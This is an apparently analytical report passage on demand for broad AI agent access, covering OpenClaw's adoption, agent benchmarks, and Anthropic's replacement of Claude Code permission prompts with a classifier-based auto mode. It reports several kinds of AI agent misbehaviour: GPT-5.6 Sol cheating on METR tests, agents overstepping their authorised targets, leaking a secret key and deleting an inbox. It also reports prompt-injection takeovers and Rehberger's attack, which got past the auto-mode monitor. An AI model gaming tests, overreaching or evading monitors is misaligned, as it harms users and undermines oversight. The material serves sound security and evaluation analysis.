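OpenClaw is better evidence of direct demand, because people installed it without a large AI company selling it to them. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025, first calling it Clawd and then Moltbot. The free, open-source program runs on a user's own computer or a rented one, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and passes them to the user's chosen language model.

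OpenClaw's website advertises "Full System Access", which lets the agent browse the web, fill in forms, read and write files, and run shell commands. Users can choose whether to run it in a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* lists what such an agent needs to work for someone, including login details for the person's accounts, local files, and keys for the language model. OpenClaw can also extend itself by installing skills (add-on instructions and programs) from a marketplace or by changing its own code, so a list of its abilities made on the day of installation may be out of date a week later.

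When Steinberger announced the final name at the end of January 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 GitHub stars and its site had received 2 million visitors in one week. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors by 15 February, less than three months after the first code appeared. By May it had passed 360,000 stars.

Stars are a poor measure of use, because giving one takes almost no effort and people rarely remove them when they stop using a program. The project's website, citing the magazine Fast Company, says half a million systems run OpenClaw. That is a better measure, but it doesn't show how many people use the program regularly. *Microsoft launches Scout, an OpenClaw-inspired personal assistant* (2026) said the project's momentum tailed off after OpenAI hired its founder, a decline that star counts would hardly show. People who install experimental software from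 GitHub are also more technical, and probably more tolerant of risk, than most ChatGPT customers.

It's also unclear which of OpenClaw's features its users wanted. The program remembers earlier conversations, works from chat apps people already use, and keeps its records on the user's machine. Someone might install it for any of those reasons and run it in a sandbox. The adoption counts don't include how many users chose full access. Still, the jobs that users praise on the website, such as clearing an inbox, submitting health claims or controlling an air purifier, all require some permission to act.

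One of those users reported that OpenClaw had misread a reply and sent an email that started a fight with an insurance company. The company then reopened a claim it had been rejecting, and the user thanked the agent. The website's owners selected this story, but it shows that some people will accept quite serious mistakes when the results happen to please them.

O'Reilly, a technology publisher, explains the timing differently. It argues that OpenClaw succeeded because the models had become better at combining tools and recovering from errors. It compares OpenClaw with AutoGPT, which appeared in 2023 and attracted stars at a similar rate, but whose agents got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, so people soon left. If that is right, many users already wanted an AI that acts by 2023, and adoption was limited because it didn't work. Demand is then hard to separate from usefulness,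 because people try an agent when they like the idea but keep using it only if it is useful.

### Known risks and continued adoption

OpenClaw's users had plenty of warning. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) quotes one of the earliest warnings, in which the security company Snyk described shell access to the user's machine as "one prompt injection away from disaster". It also cites a test of six OpenClaw-type systems with various models, which found significant vulnerabilities in every system. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) reports Oasis Security's finding that a malicious web page could take over an agent on the user's computer during ordinary browsing, without the user installing a browser plugin or approving anything.

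Some of the criticism concerns the design and would still apply if programmers fixed every bug. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls such agents "highly capable yet insecure by default" because they combine untrusted material, independent action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop. All of these also make the product attractive. For example, an assistant that acts on incoming email has to read messages from strangers.

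*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports an automated scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 warnings, 615 of which (90.4%) the scanner classified as likely false alarms. Most of these concerned the broad privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, which the scanner treated as part of the design. This is fair if the aim is to find programming errors, but a malicious extension can still misuse privileges that were granted intentionally. The scan also found a skill containing instructions for the agent to change its long-term memory file, which could affect its behaviour in later sessions.

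Steinberger was open about all of this. OpenClaw's January announcement listed 34 security-related changes and included a warning to users that prompt injection remained unsolved across the industry. People kept installing it. Some presumably understood the warning and accepted the risk, perhaps using a spare computer, and others may not have read it. According to *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger next aimed to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he said would need much more thought about safety.

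### How the large companies responded

Within weeks, the large AI companies were competing for the project and its founder. Gizmodo reported that Meta tried to buy OpenClaw, and Steinberger said Zuckerberg had been briefly obsessed with it, but Steinberger joined OpenAI on 15 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). He expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products (The Decoder, *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*). OpenAI and Amazon are now among the foundation's donors.

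The evidence of imitation is strongest for Microsoft, because the company states it openly. Microsoft (2026) announced that it had built Scout on OpenClaw and its own Work IQ technology, and that the agent would handle meeting preparation, scheduling conflicts and routine tasks "without asking". According to another Microsoft account, the work began with an employee named Shahine, who had built a group of OpenClaw agents, which he called Lobster, to organise family travel and reminders. Eight weeks in, he had nine of them running all the time. After he showed the system to colleagues, the company put him in charge of bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, its suite of office software.

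Microsoft had studied the dangers before Scout appeared. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites guidance on running OpenClaw safely, with identity, isolation and runtime risk in its title, that Microsoft's security team published on 19 February, less than four months before Scout. Microsoft also arranged for OpenClaw to run in isolated containers on Windows, which stopped an agent from deleting every file on the desktop, according to a comment on the project's website. So Microsoft copied the broad access but added limits, which may well be safer than leaving employees to install OpenClaw themselves.

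The evidence about Meta is good but indirect. Unnamed people familiar with the project told Mann that the company was training an agent inspired by OpenClaw. Gizmodo added that Meta had built closed copies of sites like Reddit, Etsy and DoorDash for the agent to practise in. The attempted purchase makes it very plausible that Meta was imitating OpenClaw. As Gizmodo noted in its headline, Meta went ahead even after OpenClaw had deleted the entire inbox of one of Meta's safety leaders.

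Smaller companies copied OpenClaw as well. The owner of AI.com advertised what he called an easy and secure version during the Super Bowl, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name there. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) says that commercial agents frequently take inspiration or code directly from open-source projects like OpenClaw.

A company that copies a popular free program is partly responding to demand, since the program's popularity shows what people want. There is weaker evidence that companies widen access merely to match each other. Gemini Spark appeared after OpenClaw and before Scout, but the timing doesn't show why Google released it. Reuters (2026) linked the launch of ChatGPT Work to stronger competition and rising demand for agents, without separating the two. OpenAI had rivals to worry about by July 2026, but it had also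 been widening ChatGPT's access for three years, and a million people were already using its coding agent for work other than coding. It might well have released ChatGPT Work that summer even if Anthropic had never built Cowork.

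## Do benchmarks reward wider access?

AI companies also compete on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with published scores. Benchmarks can favour systems with more access. Some tasks are impossible without it, such as configuring a server or filing an expense claim across several websites. Others are questions that a model can answer unaided but will probably answer better with a search engine and somewhere to run code.

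### Tests that need a shell or a desktop

Agents need a shell to complete the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls the standard benchmark for agents that work by command line. Its 89 tasks include compiling code, training models and debugging. Each comes with a written instruction, an isolated container, a sample solution, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Because the checks look at the state of the container, a chatbot without a shell could describe every command correctly and still score zero. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 21 of a sample of 36 tasks using the benchmark's own agent software, which types into a terminal session that stays open between commands.

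*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) requires agents to use a whole desktop computer. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's guide, find the right amounts in emails and on a bank's website, respond to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The bank's website and the other main sites are copies that the researchers host. In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes.

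In practice, desktop tests also measure shell use. The models saw the desktop through screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard, but about a quarter of their actions were terminal commands, nearly as many as clicks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a direct way to run shell commands on the test machine, which the main official entries typically lack, so its scores reflect that extra access as well as the model.

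Benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench require a model to have access only during the test. A company can run the test in a disposable container and then sell the same model as a chatbot that only gives advice. But it would be advertising a skill that its customers couldn't use, so a good score gives it some reason to sell the access too.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, which a model can attempt with or without tools. The official leaderboard concentrates on models without them. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* fills that gap, and complains that other lists often mix scores for the full exam with scores for its text-only questions. Comparing one company's score with tools to another company's score without them therefore says little about the value of tools. It is safer to compare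 results from a developer that tested the same model both ways, as Anthropic and DeepSeek did:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Net reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points | 30% |

The Anthropic figures come from a web summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the DeepSeek figures from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which quotes DeepSeek's model card. Two pairs are too few for a general estimate, and both are the developers' own results. DeepSeek's card doesn't detail the tools. Anthropic's version with tools allowed web search, page reading and code execution, but it also summarised the conversation every 50,000 tokens (small pieces of text) and let the model use up to 3 million in total. Some of the 7.9 points may come from the summarising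 and the large token limit.

Web access also creates a new way to cheat, because people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked known sources of these discussions, had another model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it in one of the discussions. A better check later found three more cases for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic lowered its with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0% (Anthropic, 2026).

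The gains fit Gwern's claim that action improves intelligence, but they come from fairly modest access, because the exam doesn't require a user's logins, files or credit card.

### The ARC-AGI-3 harness gap

A score can also depend heavily on parts of the harness unrelated to access. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

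This gap concerns context management, not shell or browser access. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. At the level that produced the 99.9%, it scored 54.8% on the Standard harness. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

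ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run code in a sandbox. The model built its own tools, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these runs separately, as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

People often leave out the harness when they repeat a score. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement. Measuring how much a shell adds to a score requires holding memory settings constant, which the Anthropic comparison above doesn't quite do.

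### Do scores change what companies sell?

Launch posts show which results a seller expects to impress people. In announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed computer use and browsing first among the fields in which it claimed the best performance, ahead of software engineering and science. It headed a later section "The world's best computer use model". In the launch post for GPT-5.6, it cited Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in which agents can use a shell, files and the web. OpenAI clearly thinks that these scores help to sell its models. The posts don't show that OpenAI widened a product's access to raise a score, or that a customer chose a product because of one. A business might instead run its own trial or stay with its current supplier.

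In one well-documented case, testing changed to match existing products. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off older history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so the products did not need to change. OpenAI urged people who compare models to rely on tests that match the products. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both kinds of harness.

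OpenAI's recommendation is reasonable, since customers use the product and not a stripped-down version. But if every test gave a model exactly the tools its product offers, a company that withheld a shell would have its model tested without one, and the restriction would lower the model's score. This doesn't happen when every model gets the same tools.

There is also a good case that benchmarks mostly follow demand. *OSWorld 2.0* names Claude Cowork, Codex and OpenClaw as products already in use, and says evaluation has not kept pace with them. It also estimates the share of the wage bill its tasks represent, with document preparation the largest category at 23.8%. Other researchers built benchmarks around OpenClaw within months of its release. If companies had already widened access before these tests appeared, the tests can't explain that decision.

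In other cases the order is less clear. Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 web tasks, dates from 2023, well before OpenAI released Operator. The original OSWorld appeared in 2024, the same year Anthropic first let developers try computer control. These early tests may have given developers a target before there was much of a market. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal tests often differ from what developers really do, so high scores may not show competence at routine work. Benchmarks probably influence which skills companies improve and advertise, but the evidence that they cause companies to widen access is weaker than the evidence of direct demand from OpenClaw.

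### When a forbidden action costs points

If a benchmark checks only whether the task got done, breaking rules doesn't lower an agent's score. *OSGuard* (2026) took tasks that an agent could already complete and added hazards to them. In 37.8% of runs, the agent reached the goal but violated at least one safety constraint, which ordinary scoring would have missed. The reported percentages imply only about 45 runs, so the exact rate is uncertain.

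*OSWorld 2.0* reports safety separately from its main score. One agent uploaded a software project but leaked a secret key with it. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway. Across 216 runs by two leading models, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. Some of those shortcuts may be harmless, but the paper describes a tendency to force a way past obstacles when a careful assistant would stop and ask.

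A few benchmarks do count such actions as failures. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, give each attempt a score of:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Robustness means recovery from tool errors, and α and β are weights that add up to 1. If the agent takes any forbidden action, safety drops to zero and so does the whole score. But the 125 rules about forbidden actions cover only 86 of the 300 tasks. In a check of more than 2,000 runs by five models, the graders found 27 safety violations. At that rate, the penalty lowers the average score by less than 1.5 points. That could change the order of two models with close scores, but would hardly change the overall ranking unless one model committed most of the violations. The method of grading also matters, because an AI judge that read the full transcripts missed 12 of the 27 violations, which fixed rules had caught.

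*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) scored the same browser agents with and without a penalty for breaking rules, such as asking before deleting a record or staying out of financial reports. When only completions that obeyed every rule counted, the average success rate fell from 24.3% to 15.0%. The three agents kept the same ranking, but the leader lost the most, falling from about 34% to 20%. The weakest fell only from 12.8% to 10.3%, apparently because it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter. All three ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so the rates themselves are out of date.

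The scoring of cheating changed a ranking much more when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It normally counts cheating, which means breaking the test's rules or exploiting loopholes in it, as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this method gave Sol about 11.3 hours, less than Claude Mythos. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, which would have put Sol far ahead. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. R&D World quotes METR's warning that none of these figures is a robust measurement. METR (2026) had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating on a test isn't the same as harming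 a user, but a buyer who saw only the largest figure would badly misjudge the model.

Some scoring rules penalise caution. *LiveClawBench* (2026) tests models on the kind of work people give OpenClaw. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 and another strong model, GLM-5.2, sometimes worked out the right action but stopped before sending the email or submitting the form. Opus 4.8 came ninth of 17 models, though it is unclear how much of that is due to caution, since the models differ in many other ways. A customer could approve a finished email in a few seconds, but a test that requires the email to be sent counts the pause as a failure. On the benchmark's 12 separate safety cases, GLM-5.2 scored 58.6 and the overall leader, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3.

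Unsafe behaviour does not reliably earn more points, though. *AcademiClaw* (2026) tested six models and found only weak correlations between safety and task scores. A restriction can raise a score if the test penalises broken rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added automatic checks that blocked rule-breaking actions in 50 airline customer-service tasks. The success rate of a small model, GPT-4o mini, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and most of the improvement came on tasks where a check had blocked an action. The checks changed the test environment, so the result isn't comparable with public leaderboard scores.

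Sellers have also begun to advertise restraint. OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and one safety test can't replace the others. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a combined score from several agent-safety benchmarks correlated at 0.60 with ordinary task success. A customer who picks the agent with the best safety score may therefore partly be picking the most capable one.

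## Why did command-by-command approval of shell access give way?

Customers have to work with an agent's safeguards every day, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the most noticeable one was the permission prompt. At launch, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this the simplest possible defence. The company thought it would suit developers, who can read shell commands, know which ones delete things, and already install software written by strangers several times a week.

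Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking by default and gave most of these decisions to a second AI model.

### How users treated the prompts

Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

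The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most requests are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an optional automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, and it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a plan is a draft, and people send drafts back for many reasons unrelated to safety.

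Users' settings are better evidence because they show people removing the check on purpose. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had used this bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, though that click may cover only one harmless command.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python", for example, lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had a rule like the Python one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active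 users or only of those with rules. Even if they cover only users with rules, about a quarter of all active users had in effect approved every command in advance.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users gradually give up approval prompts. Those with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that people were moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It therefore advised policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, saying that such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

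This is probably true of some users, but part of the increase is automatic, because someone who has turned off the prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Danger was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have concerned it.

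A person also has to be watching to interrupt an agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who looks away for five minutes during such a long turn can miss a deletion that takes one second.

### Fatigue and uninformative prompts

Anthropic says developers who use approval prompts must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. It has found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see a dangerous one about every two working weeks, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones.

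Independent research on code review has found a similar decline in attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone else checks before they are added to a project. Over 11,429 reviews, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written requests fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' requests had not become shorter either, although size is only a rough guide to how hard a change is to check. These reviewers could see the finished work, while most permission prompts show less.

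A prompt can fail even when the user reads it carefully, because it may show a command without showing what the command will do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the prompt had shown the command but not its effect. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

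Developers have sensible criteria for approving an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. The practitioners considered an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running, and they were stricter about sensitive data and destructive commands. How closely they checked also depended on time pressure and trust. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference. A "don't ask again" button does roughly that, and it can turn a single approval by a tired developer into a permanent rule.

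### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's replacement is called auto mode. It uses a classifier, which here means a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, to which the company later added some categories that the classifier should never approve:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also follows narrow rules that the user has written, but suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
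2. It allows edits to files in the project folder, because version control (software that records each change) lets the user review them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. A quick first check gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it objects, the model considers the action again and reasons through the case.
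4. The classifier compares the action with more than twenty block rules, a short list of exceptions, and what the user asked for. It is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

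The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because they might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans that material and adds a warning if it looks suspicious.

The quick first check alone would have caught more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's early tests, it missed 6.6% of a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic chose the version with fewer false alarms, which seems reasonable because people would probably bypass a classifier that blocked one in twelve harmless actions. But it means users' impatience helped determine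 how strict the replacement could be, just as it had with the prompts.

### The classifier against human reviewers

For its main comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

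The testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so having them check its decisions would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. They also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

That decline is the most convincing part of the study, because it comes from comparing testers under the same conditions. Even so, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The 13.6% figure is harder to apply to ordinary work. The testers were in a specially built environment, so their own projects weren't at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Clearly dangerous commands are also likely to be the easiest for a classifier to catch.

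The 17% miss rate came from only 52 cases, though they were harder ones. Each was a real action by Claude Code at Anthropic that an employee had rejected or someone had flagged later, so attentive people had caught at least some of them in time. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In its account of the design, Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

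Human reviewers did better in a smaller independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

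The rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the model. Individual approval therefore beat the model by about 5.6 points, though a gap that small means little in a study of this size. From Yan's counts, people who approved each action seem to have stopped roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to read, and more than a third of those were overreach, so they had less time to get bored and more reason to stay alert.

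Writing rules in advance didn't help much because people usually put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 themselves.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had opted in to data use. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

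These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison is misleading if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. Users also choose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that can go badly wrong, and auto mode would look safer even if the two methods were equally good. The model's grades could also be wrong, and Anthropic's announcement reports no human check of them.

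Apollo Research tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by adding synthetic ones to records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to the unseen attacks, where the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary use. It also commissioned prompt-injection tests from Trajectory Labs, and none of the attacks on auto mode succeeded.

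Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests except Yan's, and it had a commercial interest in the result. The tests are good evidence that the classifier does better than someone who clicks through prompts without reading them, but much weaker evidence that it does better than someone paying attention.

### The commercial case for fewer prompts

Anthropic promoted auto mode for its speed as well as its safety. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. It's unclear how much of that increase auto mode caused, because teams that adopt new features early may already be heavier users. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

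Customers' accounts make the demand easier to believe. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building his own version of auto mode before Anthropic released it. His prototype sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine ones (about 90%) and referred sensitive ones to a person. Zhou's colleagues hated answering prompts, but the company couldn't let them skip the checks for security and legal reasons. He later described leaving an agent to work from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. Under the old default, the agent would have stopped at its first unapproved shell command and waited for someone to approve it.

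Anthropic chose which customers to feature, but those customers probably wouldn't have built their own replacements for the approval prompt if it hadn't bothered them. Together with the settings data, these replacements are more direct evidence of user demand than OpenClaw's GitHub stars. Paying customers were already removing the approval prompts, and Anthropic made that easier while adding a safeguard that bypass mode lacked.

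Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation used by the classifier. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers, and for businesses that use Claude through cloud companies, so that administrators could review it. In August, Anthropic expected to make it the default for both groups within about a month. In its October update, Anthropic still described the Enterprise change as upcoming and promised to email administrators first. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for their whole organisation. Some companies didn't wait, including Garner Health, which made it the default for all 550 employees.

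Even enthusiastic users kept approving some actions themselves. Zhou reviews the agent's comments on other people's code before it posts them. An engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Rehberger's attack and the case for sandboxes

Less than two weeks after the new default took effect, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got Claude Code to run hostile code without auto mode stopping it. Rehberger claimed that the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the problem and tried to shut down the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the shutdown command.

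The 80% is Rehberger's own figure for one attack, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter anything like it. It still shows the limits of a low miss rate on a fixed set of attacks, because a real attacker can keep trying until something works and then reuse that method.

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating the attack as a security flaw. It replied that auto mode was a convenience feature, and that it didn't expect the best-effort classifier to catch a determined attack assembled from individually harmless steps. Anthropic considered the real boundary to be operating-system isolation together with control of network traffic. This is consistent with its test results, since a classifier can be better than a tired person and still be unreliable against an attacker. But a customer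 who had read only the August announcement, which said auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure, could easily have expected more protection.

Rehberger similarly recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox, monitoring them, restricting their network connections, and keeping home folders, passwords and access keys out of their reach.

Claude Code already had a sandbox, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced that October as a remedy for approval fatigue. The agent can run shell commands without asking as long as they stay within certain folders and connect only to approved servers, and the user gets a prompt if a command needs to go further. In Anthropic's own use, this cut prompts by 84%. The operating system enforces the limits on every program the agent starts, so nobody has to work out what a command is for.

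Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's private files to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could easily escape the sandbox and get network access. With both in place, hostile code can still damage the project folder, but the rest of the computer should be safe.

However, a sandbox takes work to maintain. Each new tool needs configuring, and a task that needs the wider network or another part of the computer will not run until someone makes an exception. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that a sandbox limits access only if someone has configured it correctly. Auto mode needs much less configuration, which probably explains some of its appeal.

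Anthropic intended auto mode to work alongside a sandbox. Its launch post for the test version, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Anthropic later called auto mode one layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". It also says in its documentation that isolation matters most when the agent works unattended or with fewer prompts. But in its August announcement, Anthropic made only the classifier the default and left the sandbox as a separate choice.

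Anthropic was stricter with Cowork, its agent for general office work. It reasoned that people who can't read shell commands shouldn't have to approve them, so it confined the code the agent runs to a virtual machine, where it can reach only the folders the user has shared.

### Codex and what failed

Codex's sandbox is on by default. On a user's own computer, Codex can normally edit files and run commands within the project folder, with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond those limits. OpenAI added an optional automatic reviewer in April 2026.

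| Product and setting | What runs without review | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code at launch | Reading files | The user |
| Claude Code with the optional sandbox | Commands within set folders and approved servers | The user |
| Claude Code in auto mode, the default on most plans since August 2026 | Reading, and edits in the project folder | A classifier |
| Codex by default | Edits and commands in the project folder, without network access | The user |
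| Codex with automatic review | The same | A separate AI agent |

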